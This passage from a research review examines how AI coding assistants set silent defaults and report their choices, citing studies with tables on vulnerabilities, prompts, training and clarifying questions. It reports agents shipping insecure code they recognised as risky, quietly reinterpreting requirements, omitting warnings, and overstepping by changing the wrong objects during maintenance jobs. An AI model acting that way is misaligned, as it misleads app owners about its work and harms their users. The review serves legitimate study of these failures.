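Either the model's code or the platform's setting can protect an app when the other doesn't. An internal staff rota with no login is safe enough if the platform restricts it to the company's employees, and a public address does little harm if the app has a sound login. The bank's data was exposed because it had neither protection. The clinic can't rely on a private setting, because patients need to reach the booking page. If the staff's list of patients is in the same app, only the code can keep the public from seeing the list.

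## What assistants disclose and what developers notice

The owners of the exposed apps could have fixed many of these problems if they had known about them. An owner can find out if the assistant reports its choices or if she notices a problem herself. Researchers have studied both routes, but mostly for security flaws and rarely for settings such as how long the app keeps data.

### Risks that agents recognised but did not fix

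Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, running each task three times in each of eight set-ups that varied the model, the harness and the wording of the request. The original vulnerability, or a similar one, came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. The researchers then read the traces of those runs, which record what the agent wrote and did, to check whether it had recognised the risk. In 90 of the 434 runs (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and shipped the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, a code comment or a recommendation in place of a fix.

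This doesn't mean that agents ignore a fifth of the risks they recognise, because the researchers counted only runs that reproduced a vulnerability. In many of the other 1,246 runs, the agent may have recognised the same risk and dealt with it. Agents may also have had the relevant knowledge in more than 90 of the failed runs, since a trace shows only what the agent wrote down. The models in *Broken by Default*, for example, could identify most of their own proven flaws when asked.

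Suppose an agent builds the clinic's photo upload without a deletion date. The owner could remain unaware of this for any of three reasons:

- The agent never considered deletion, so it had nothing to report.
- The agent considered deletion while planning, decided that nobody had asked for it, and told the owner only that uploads now work.
- The agent wrote "TODO: delete old photos" in a code comment, which a programmer might find but the owner would not.

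An agent that has already considered deletion only needs to mention it to the owner. If it never considered deletion, something else, such as a checklist in the harness, has to raise the question.

In the audited apps, the login code that didn't check passwords and the function that stored tokens in Base64 both had comments like the one about old photos. Deng and colleagues don't report in how many of the 90 runs the agent warned the user in its message and in how many it only left a comment in the code. The difference matters because an owner who reads a plain warning can ask for a fix.

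The most direct way to measure disclosure would be to compare an agent's closing summary with the finished app and count the settings missing from the summary. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The controlled tests of defaults didn't cover the agents' messages, and the assistant that removed encryption without notice is only one example. Researchers who keep full traces probably already have the summaries needed for a count.

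### Requirements that agents reinterpret

An agent may also fail to report a choice because it does not treat the choice as a departure from the request. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) use the term "specification satisficing" for cases where an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The term comes from "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough.

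In the main example, an agent was extending a Python library that converts data into structured objects. It had to add a function that used new data to repair fields that had failed to convert, while preserving the fields that had converted correctly. The agent first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields, but then switched to a design that could also overwrite the good ones. In its reasoning, it wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of its 69 tests.

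To find more cases, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they wrote any code and asked which requirements they had concluded could be handled differently. Across 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one case of satisficing in 61, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The table applies the four kinds of reason to an invented requirement that the clinic's patients be able to delete their photos.

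| The agent's reason | How it might sound for the clinic | Cases, GPT-5.6 Luna | Cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | "Delete" can mean hiding the photo from the patient's page | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations will not arise | Nobody will want to delete a photo from a cancelled appointment | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | The photo is gone from the app, so a copy on the server doesn't matter | 19 | 32 |
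| The requirement conflicts with another | The clinic wants complete records, so the photo has to stay | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | 90 | 227 |

These counts are approximate. Some reports describe choices the agent had not yet settled, and an agent asked to list departures may include some it would never have put into the code. Two AI models sorted the reports, and a researcher checked only those on which the models disagreed.

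The wording of the question seemed to affect what the agents disclosed. Wang and Zhang presented their message as coming from the people who had written the task and might revise it, and asked the agent to act as their adviser. The agent then checked each choice it had reported against the task. With both steps, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49.6% of the tasks, compared with 43.4% when it worked normally. Asking the same question directly, without the adviser role, brought no improvement. When asked to check its plan for mistakes, the agent completed 44.2%.

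Wang and Zhang argue that an agent that has accepted its own reason sees no mistake to report. This is plausible, but the gap between 49.6% and 43.4% is only seven tasks, from one run of each version, and the completion rate measures disclosure only indirectly. If they are right, a clinic owner who asks "Did you leave anything out?" may get a reassuring answer from an agent that has reinterpreted one of her requirements. Privacy International's novice had a similar problem when asking an assistant directly about a mistake.

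The user had stated all these requirements, so the study doesn't measure silent defaults. But the problem could well be worse for matters the user never raised. The clinic's request includes nothing about how long to keep photos, so even an agent that carefully compared the code with the request would find no mismatch on that point.

### Warnings about vulnerable code

*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often assistants warn users. ChatGPT and Gemini can save a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. The researchers saved an insecure preference for each of 100 Python tasks, each time using the wording "Please remember that I prefer [method] for ease of debugging". They then requested the code three times in new conversations and checked whether it was vulnerable and whether the assistant warned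 the user.

They also put the same preference into the request itself and, separately, into the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions.

| Where the insecure preference was | Outputs with vulnerable code (ChatGPT / Gemini) | Vulnerable outputs with a warning | Outputs that mentioned the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% / 55% | 22% / 14% | 0% / 0% |
| Saved in memory | 64% / 70% | 28% / 15% | 2% / 10% |
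| In the request | 61% / 62% | 67% / 58% | 56% / 57% |
| In the system prompt | 58% / 62% | 40% / 42% | 15% / 29% |

Even with no stored preference, ChatGPT gave no warning for about four in five of its vulnerable programs, and Gemini gave none for six in seven. A vibe coder who doesn't read the code would have seen even fewer warnings, because the researchers included those in code comments.

Stored preferences raised the share of all outputs that were vulnerable and had no warning by about five points for ChatGPT (from 41% to 46%) and 12 for Gemini (from 47% to 60%). This share is a better measure than the "risk-warning gap" that Chen and colleagues use to conclude that stored preferences weaken the assistants' tendency to warn. Their gap is the rise in the vulnerability rate minus the rise in the warning rate, which comes to 5.4 points for ChatGPT and 14.0 for Gemini. The two rates have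 different denominators, because the vulnerability rate is a share of all outputs and the warning rate is a share of the vulnerable ones. The warning rate itself rose slightly with stored preferences.

When the preference was in the request, both assistants warned about most of their vulnerable code, so they could recognise many of the risks. When the same preference was in memory, they seldom gave a warning and hardly ever mentioned that the preference had influenced the code. One task involved loading settings with pickle, a Python tool that can run commands hidden in the data. Gemini wrote vulnerable code with and without the stored preference for pickle, but warned about it only when the preference was absent.

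The result for the system prompt may matter most to customers of commercial app builders, because platforms usually put their own instructions there. If a platform told the model to keep all uploads forever, these figures suggest that the model often wouldn't mention it. But the researchers wrote the preference as if it came from the user, and a real platform's instructions would look different.

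The study is close to a worst case, since each stored preference matched the flaw its task was designed to bring out. The warning figures also come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025, and later models may warn more often. But the situation is realistic. A developer might turn off a security check for an afternoon of debugging, let the assistant save that as a preference, and get the same setting months later in an app for real patients. Saving a different preference didn't remove the old one in either assistant. ChatGPT replaced the old preference only when the new one explicitly contradicted it, and Gemini kept both even then.

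### Experiments on developers' own code

The best-known experiment on whether people catch an assistant's mistakes is now mostly of historical interest. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave 47 people, most of them students, a set of short programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

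| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. Among them, those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

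The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the table suggests. The comparison group had 14 people, so 21% is three people. When the researchers combined all the tasks and allowed for experience, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). For the database task, the paper gives the share of the comparison group whose code was open to SQL injection as 7% in its text but 21% in its table. The difference between the groups is significant only if the 7% figure is used.

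Other experiments have had different results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two small ones. Among 58 students who wrote a shopping list program in C, those with an assistant introduced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. In a test with 25 students and professionals, using GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure answers on the harder task and made no difference on the easier one.

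Jost and colleagues then ran their own, larger experiment, paying 159 freelance developers to build registration, login and a personal list of links for a small web app. The developers used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Each app got one point for each of five common kinds of vulnerability it avoided. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, and Gemini did not fully make up for a lack of experience.

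With 53 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a medium-sized difference but might have missed a small one. The researchers also had to drop 30 people who used the wrong tools, which could have made the groups less comparable. It is still much better evidence than the earlier experiments on whether today's developers write less secure code with an assistant, and it found no sign of a large effect in either direction.

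For silent defaults, though, the sample size matters less than the fact that the researchers told all the participants to pay attention to security. The experiment therefore shows what developers achieve when they are looking for problems, but people who vibe code a booking app usually don't look for them.

### What professionals notice when nobody mentions security

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied developers in conditions closer to ordinary work. The researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task that did not mention security, using Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. The participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow what they were paying attention to.

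None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in an interview. (Another passage of the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Several had described specific vulnerabilities in the interview but didn't ask the agent to avoid them. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers with an assistant tend to think about security when they review the code instead of when they write it. That fits what they saw, but they didn't observe the same people working without AI, and those people might have put security off then too.

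Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One was building a function for updating a user's profile, and she was the only one of the six participants on that task who noticed the problem. The agent's code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. In the clinic's app, a patient could use such a flaw to change someone else's contact details.

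The task had specified that the request should contain a user ID. The agent followed the instructions but left out a check that the ID belonged to the logged-in user. A reviewer who compared the code with the description would have found that they matched.

After finishing his task, the other participant asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. It raised the risk of attacks that overload the server, which he said he hadn't thought of. So a direct question can work, despite Wang and Zhang's results. But he asked about weaknesses in finished code, while they asked agents to report where they had departed from their instructions, and an agent may be better at finding weaknesses than at reporting its own departures.

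Years of experience did not predict who would notice a problem, but all the participants had between one and five years, so the study provides little evidence about more experienced developers. The setting may have made participants less careful. One was satisfied with the agent's code during the session but said he wouldn't be satisfied with it in his actual job. But the interview beforehand should have made them more alert to security than usual. The participants were also professionals who could read the code, and someone who can't would presumably notice less.

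Less is known about privacy. *AI-based Programming Assistants for Privacy-related Code Generation* (Madampe, Grundy and Arachchilage, 2025) surveyed 51 developers about how well assistants met their expectations for code that protects personal data. Some said they distrusted the generated code, habitually double-checked it or wanted the assistant to give warnings.

The wish for warnings is useful evidence of what developers want. The reported double-checking is weaker evidence of what they catch, because Bappy and colleagues found that developers often described their habits inaccurately. Even careful checking can miss an omission. A developer could read the clinic's upload function and not notice that it never deletes a photo, because nothing in the function draws attention to the missing step.

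### Why people keep defaults

Behavioural research suggests that noticing a default is often not enough to make someone change it. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), combined 58 studies that compared opt-in with opt-out choices. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when they had to opt in, an effect of that size means that roughly three quarters would end up with it when they had to opt out. The results varied a lot, and some studies found no effect.

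The true average is probably smaller, because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed more than 200 studies of "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimated effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The studies covered reminders, labels and other methods as well as defaults, so this result doesn't show that defaults have no effect, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.68 as precise.

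Neither number applies directly to silent defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons people keep a default: changing it takes effort, it looks like a recommendation, and people treat it as something they already have. The last two apply only if a person knows that the default exists. The clinic's owner has never heard of the unlimited retention period, so she will keep it until something goes wrong or somebody tells her, whatever she thinks about effort or recommendations.

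The research applies once an assistant does tell her about the setting. If it says the app keeps photos for 30 days and offers to change this, she will probably leave the setting alone, especially if she assumes the assistant chose it for a good reason. She would know more than before, but the retention period would still mostly be the assistant's choice.

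## Whether instructions change the defaults

People seldom change defaults, so it may be more effective to give the assistant better instructions before it writes code. Several of the studies described earlier tested this by adding an instruction to some of their prompts. Their results range from no remaining problems to almost no change.

| Study | Instruction added | What the researchers counted | Without it | With it |
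|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao, Xing and colleagues | 31 privacy guidelines for Android | Risky instances in 120 apps | 219 | 0 |
| *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* | One sentence naming SOC 2 | Share of expected protections, by task and model | 47% to 88% | 86% to 100% |
| *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* | One paragraph of security requirements | Scanner findings in web apps | Baseline | About a third fewer |
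| *Broken by Default* | A general security request that also named integer overflow | Programs with a vulnerability | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The type of weakness to avoid | Tasks with a working, secure solution | 11.8% | 15.1% |

The sentence in the Vanta study said that the data was sensitive and that SOC 2 applied, but named no protections. It helped most on the tasks where the models had done worst. For Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the average score rose by 43 points on the storage script and 46 on the upload handler. The storage scripts blocked public access and kept an access log, and the upload handlers no longer included the debugging console or open downloads.

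The login service gained only four points on average, and Fable 5 scored 86% with and without the sentence. The study's reported gain of 23 to 50 points leaves out the login service. No login service had a hook for a second login factor, a way to disable old accounts or the flags that restrict cookies, though the missing flags may not matter because the services used tokens instead of cookies. The study concludes that users have to name such protections individually, which is plausible, but it didn't test a prompt that named them. It also tested only one program for each model, task and prompt. Gains of several checklist items are probably real, but the exact percentages could easily change in a second run.

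In *Broken by Default*, the instruction made much less difference. The researchers repeated 50 tasks with five older models, this time telling them to follow best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The number of vulnerable programs fell from 162 to 152 out of 250. Code for passwords and cryptography improved a little, but code for memory allocation hardly changed, even though the main danger there is overflow, which the models had been told to guard against.

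Zhao and colleagues' SusVibes prompts already included a general security reminder, which made the baseline harder to improve on. Naming the exact type of weakness produced six more working, secure solutions across 186 tasks, while the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. In another version, the agent first had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list. It chose about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and still often missed the right one. The share of working solutions fell to 50.0%, and 14.5% of tasks had a solution that was both working and secure.

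### Replaying 70 vulnerabilities

In the most detailed comparison of instructions, Deng and colleagues replayed 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, covering every failure mode except hallucination. For each vulnerability, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same function again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, an ordinary harness and a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven set-ups changed one thing. Each set-up had three runs per vulnerability, which made 210 runs per set-up and 1,680 in total.

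| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness adds a security "skill", a file of written guidance | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
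| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The 25.7% is useful mainly as a baseline for the other set-ups, not as the rate at which agents write insecure code. An agent had already made each of these mistakes once, so the tasks were probably riskier than average. But the researchers looked only for the original flaw, and a run that avoided it could have introduced others.

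Asking for production-ready code and adding the security skill each cut the rate by more than half. The difference between those two is too small to be meaningful, and the small changes from asking for well-structured code or a review could also be chance. The breakdown by failure mode shows where the larger changes came from.

| Failure mode | Runs per set-up | Baseline | Ready for production | Security skill | Detailed request |
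|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 66 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Demo-oriented design | 42 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| Incomplete change propagation | 30 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Function-fix side effects | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Forgotten obligations | 21 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| User-dependent security | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Insecure instructions | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The phrase "ready for production" doesn't mention security, but it cut failures involving hidden security rules from 16 to four. The agent may have inferred that a demo was not enough. The last two rows are based on only four vulnerabilities each, too few to support much of a conclusion.

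The detailed request did worse than the short one in every row, and worse overall than switching to the weaker model. After reading the traces, Deng and colleagues suggest that technical instructions led the agent to follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgment about security. If the clinic's owner writes, "Save each photo in the uploads folder and return its web address," an agent could do exactly that without asking who may open the address. Similarly, when the developers in Bappy and colleagues' study specified that a request should contain a user ID, the agent didn't check whose ID it was.

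This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately. The technical details may also have steered the agent towards the original, flawed design. Sun and colleagues found a related problem with instructions about style. Telling agents to follow a project's existing conventions made them copy the security of the surrounding code more closely, which is harmful when that code is insecure. The experiment changed only one thing at a time, so it doesn't show whether adding "ready for production" to the detailed request would undo the harm.

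None of the eight set-ups prevented every flaw, and half of the 70 flaws came back in at least three set-ups. In 22% of the flaw and set-up combinations, the outcome differed among the three identical runs. So an owner who gets a secure result from a prompt can't assume that the same prompt will work next time.

### Requirements delivered as the agent writes

A fixed instruction has to cover every kind of app. The October 2026 study *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested a more selective method, in which a server matches words in the task to a catalogue and returns the short security requirements that seem to apply, such as checking all outside input. The server doesn't send any code.

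On 59 short Python tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed every security test on 26 without the requirements and on 46 with them. But it passed every functional test on only 20 tasks with the requirements, down from 25 without them. It passed all tests of both kinds on 18 tasks, up from 12, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model judged the security tests, and in two cases it passed code that hadn't run.

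The study also used BaxBench, which tests security by running real attacks on web backends. The table shows how many of the working programs withstood every attack. Its last column is for prompts that named the weaknesses the benchmark would test, which a real user couldn't know in advance.

| Run (28 tasks each) | No requirements | Requirements delivered | Tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
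| Opus 4.5 answering directly, FastAPI | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

In all three runs, the delivered requirements raised the share of working programs that were secure, but mostly because fewer programs worked. The number that were both working and secure barely changed. In the first run, six programs failed functional tests that they had passed without the requirements. Two had ordinary coding errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One of these required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test tried to register with "pass1". Refusing that password would improve the clinic's app, though rejecting a patient's valid upload would not. The functional scores therefore probably exaggerate how much the requirements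 harmed the programs.

BaxBench's score did not count several protections that appeared when the prompt included the requirements. With them, 16 of the 28 programs that Opus 4.5 wrote directly contained some form of rate or resource limiting, and 21 turned off the public description of the app's addresses. Without them, no program did either. The number with code to keep sensitive details out of logs rose from one to 16. Agents left out these sorts of protection in the Amplifying test. The study found the added protections by searching the text of the programs, so some may not work. In another test, agents wrote rate limiters but never connected them.

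The catalogue also has gaps. For one task, the server returned 41 requirements, but none concerned text-matching patterns that run very slowly. The program remained open to an attack that used such a pattern, but the prompt that named this weakness prevented it. The study's author designed the catalogue and the server, and no outside experts have reviewed the content.

### Changing the default by training

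Instructions help only if somebody supplies them. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, tried to make secure code more likely without any instruction, by retraining a tiny part of a model:

1. They showed the model examples of secure and insecure code and asked it to tell them apart.
2. They measured how strongly each neuron, a small unit inside the model, affected its errors on this task.
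3. They selected the 50 most influential neurons in each layer and grouped those that behaved alike.
4. They trained only these neurons on secure code, making the same adjustment to every neuron in a group.

The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. They compared training that changed less than 0.03% of each model's parameters with the plain instruction "write code in a secure manner".

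| Model and request | Secure C++ code | Secure Java code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary request | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| Original model, told to write securely | 51.6% | 75.0% |
| Trained model, ordinary request | 87.5% | 76.0% |
| Trained model, told to write securely | 82.9% | 80.6% |

Training improved the C++ results far more than the instruction did, but for Java the instruction worked almost as well without any training. Most of the C++ gain came from models with very low starting scores. CodeLlama rose from 6.1% to 86.6%, while the largest Gemma model, which started at 86.3%, gained just over one percentage point.

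The models' general abilities seem to decline only slightly. Scores on four tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding fell by an average of 1.03%, although two Qwen models lost more than that on the coding test. A small language model read each program to decide whether it was secure, but Thang and colleagues don't report whether the programs counted as secure also worked. The BaxBench results show that stricter code can look more secure and still fail.

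At least one of the requests was also not neutral. It asked for a program that causes a buffer overflow, the flaw the researchers wanted to prevent, by copying a long string into a space too small for it. The trained model added a size check. Users would usually want this, but a teacher preparing a demonstration of overflows would have got the wrong program. Larger commercial models may respond differently to this kind of training.

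### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that instructions prompt a model to add protections it can already produce, but don't help with errors it can't detect. The Vanta study fits this well, because a one-sentence instruction was enough to make the models write protections they had left out. *Broken by Default* fits less well, because the models it tested could often detect their own errors when they reviewed the code afterwards.

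It may instead be easier to add a separate part, such as a deletion rule, than to notice a danger while writing a line that already looks finished. An overflow check, for example, has to go everywhere the program calculates a size, and the code runs without it. But in the replay experiment, asking for production-ready code also prevented many flaws of this harder-to-notice kind, such as missing input checks. Its models were much newer than those in *Broken by Default*, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so age probably accounts for some of the difference.

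The evidence is mixed for another explanation, that specific instructions work and general ones don't. The general instruction "ready for production" did as well as a whole file of security guidance. But the neutral prompts in CIPHER also asked for production-ready cryptographic code, and about three quarters of the programs still had a vulnerability. Naming a weakness raised Opus 4.5's published rate of working, secure programs on BaxBench from 56.1% to 68.6%, but it made little difference on SusVibes.

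Specific instructions seem to help most when they tell the agent what to do. The SusVibes hint named a category of weakness, but the agent still had to find where it applied in a large project. The Android guidelines told the tools to define backup rules, which is a single step in a known file. Zhu and colleagues' one-line rule about data format was also concrete, and agents nearly always followed it. The instruction to guard against integer overflow is an exception, since it named an action but had little effect.

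Liao, Xing and colleagues based their guidelines, prompts and checks on the same ten scenarios. Their result is good evidence that coding tools can follow a list of privacy rules, but it doesn't show that the apps had no privacy problems. An app that let one patient read another's records could still have scored zero on these checks. They also don't report whether the apps still worked. The overlap between instructions and checks is smaller in the Vanta study, where the models never saw the checklist, although the researchers based it on the standard that the sentence named.

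Shared lists can't explain the whole disagreement. Zhao and colleagues named the weakness they were testing for and gained little. The server in the October study had no information about BaxBench's attacks, but the share of working programs that were secure still rose. Shared lists probably explain why the Android count fell to zero, but not why guidelines helped at all.

### Choices that the instruction leaves open

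Suppose the clinic's owner adds "ready for production" to her request. The agent may now hash passwords properly and check who can open a photo, but it still has no instruction about how long to keep photos. Mentioning SOC 2 doesn't provide one, because the standard sets objectives and each company chooses its own retention period. In the Vanta study, some of the programs gained a rule for deleting files when the prompt included a sentence about SOC 2. The checklist covered only whether a rule existed, so deleting files after 30 days or after ten years would have earned the same credit.

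The retention principle in Liao, Xing and colleagues' study is to keep data for the shortest time that the app's function requires. Somebody still has to decide how long that is. A month may be plenty for a clinic that needs a photo for one appointment, but not for one that follows a skin condition over several years.

If the agent picks 30 days and doesn't mention it, the instruction has replaced one silent default with another. The new one could be worse for the second clinic, because the owner can delete photos that the app kept for too long but can't recover a photo once the app and its backups have deleted it.

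The same problem arises earlier when requirements depend on risk. The catalogue in the October study has three levels, and an organisation is meant to choose one by rating how exposed its app is, how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure could do. The benchmarks had no such ratings, so the study used the middle level for every task. A coding assistant could also use the middle level for the clinic, and the owner might never learn that there was a choice.

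She could settle the retention question by giving the agent a clear requirement, such as "Keep photos for five years after the last appointment," but she would first have to know that the question existed.

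## Experiments with asking questions and displaying decisions

The agent could ask the owner about these defaults before it writes the code, or show her its decisions afterwards. In the real coding sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Many turns need no question, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents should have asked. To measure that, researchers have to know what information is missing from a request.

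### Guessing when a request is incomplete

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release. They worded each of 69 jobs in 32 ways, making 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. A precise wording named one object, while a vague one used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several. The correct action and the system stayed the same across all wordings of a job, so differences in behaviour came from the wording.

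The agents could run commands without approval. After each run, a program checked what had changed. A run was safe if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the job required.

| Harness and model | Safe | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
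| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Most of the other runs ended in a refusal or a plan that the agent didn't carry out. When agents did act, they overstepped 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the set-up. How precisely the prompt identified the target affected safety most. Across all set-ups, 67.9% of actions were safe when the prompt named a unique target, but only 8.6% were safe when the target was vaguest. The possible damage hardly affected whether agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would be contained and 64.0% of runs where it would spread to shared or live systems.

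These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because most of the wordings were deliberately vague and four of the five set-ups used small models.

The harness seems to affect how often an agent asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex has a built-in tool for questions, but they didn't test this by removing the tool. The extra questions didn't reduce overstepping, which stayed at about 32%, while safe actions became less common. However, nobody answered the questions, so the benchmark can't show whether answers would have helped.

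Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can see several candidates and ask which one the user means. The clinic's request offers no candidates for how long to keep photos, so nothing in it would prompt an agent to ask. One of the 69 jobs did concern retention, but the user had already raised the subject by asking agents to shorten how long a system kept its debug logs.

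### Finding questions worth asking

A system that looks for missing information will find a great deal of it, and few users would answer 40 questions before getting a booking page. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, describe a method for picking out the questions that matter:

1. A model proposes questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each. It repeats this until two rounds in a row produce nothing new or it reaches a set limit.
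2. It drops questions that have no bearing on what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite the words that answer it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It then runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in a group must agree on a result, so that a bug in one program doesn't look like a real difference.
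5. It asks the user up to five of the surviving questions, one at a time. After each reply, it checks which of the others still need an answer.

An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, works in the opposite order, first writing several programs from the same request and then asking the user questions if the programs behave differently. But a bug in one program can also make them differ, so ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions.

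Fang and colleagues compared the methods on 419 short programming tasks with missing information and 80 complete ones. For each incomplete task, the benchmark lists the questions an assistant should ask. In the table, precision is the share of a method's questions that were on the list, and recall is the share of the listed questions that the method asked.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall |
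|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | Model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Average of four models | ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| Average of four models | CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenHands | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CONTRA | 19.1% | 20.7% |

CONTRA did best with the four larger models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still missed more than 60% of the listed questions. With Qwen, it asked about three times as many of the right questions as Claude Code did. Both asked something unnecessary on 5% of the complete tasks, compared with 32.5% for OpenHands, another coding harness. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's own models, so this result is weak evidence of how often its usual customers get a useful question.

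The better questions barely improved the code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed their tests, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. The gains may be small because the models in the comparison could ask questions too, and because an answer doesn't help a model that can't write the program.

Training can also improve a model's questions. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a very small model to ask about unclear requests. Raters preferred its questions to the untrained model's for precision and focus in 68% of cases. The raters were computing students and another model had written the requests, so the result is weak evidence of what working programmers or clinic owners would find useful.

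### A choice that no test touches

CONTRA's fourth step is a problem for many of the settings the clinic left open. Suppose the model proposes the question "How long should the app keep photos?" with the answers "until someone deletes them" and "for 30 days". CONTRA keeps the question only if at least one of the test inputs shows a difference between the two answers.

| Test | Programs that keep photos | Programs that delete them after 30 days |
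|---|---|---|
| Upload a photo and open it straight away | The photo appears | The photo appears |
| Upload a photo, move the clock forward 31 days and open it | The photo appears | The photo is gone |

If every input is like the first row, CONTRA drops the question. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing this check doesn't prove that two versions behave alike. The model has both answers when it writes the inputs, so it may well write one that moves the clock. But other settings, such as encryption or the contents of the logs, don't change anything the app displays.

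The check removes some useful questions. Without it, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, but its precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. The loss of useful questions could be greater for privacy settings than for the short puzzles in this benchmark.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that may suit such settings better, because it reports decisions after the agent has written the code. One model extracts decisions from the agent's final report, while another looks for decisions in the request and the code without seeing that report. The plugin merges the two lists and uses tests to help rank the entries. In the researchers' example, someone asks for support for the Brotli compression format in a Python library that fetches web pages. The agent reports that it has added this, but the plugin points out that Brotli needs a newer version of another library than the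 project requires, so some users won't get it.

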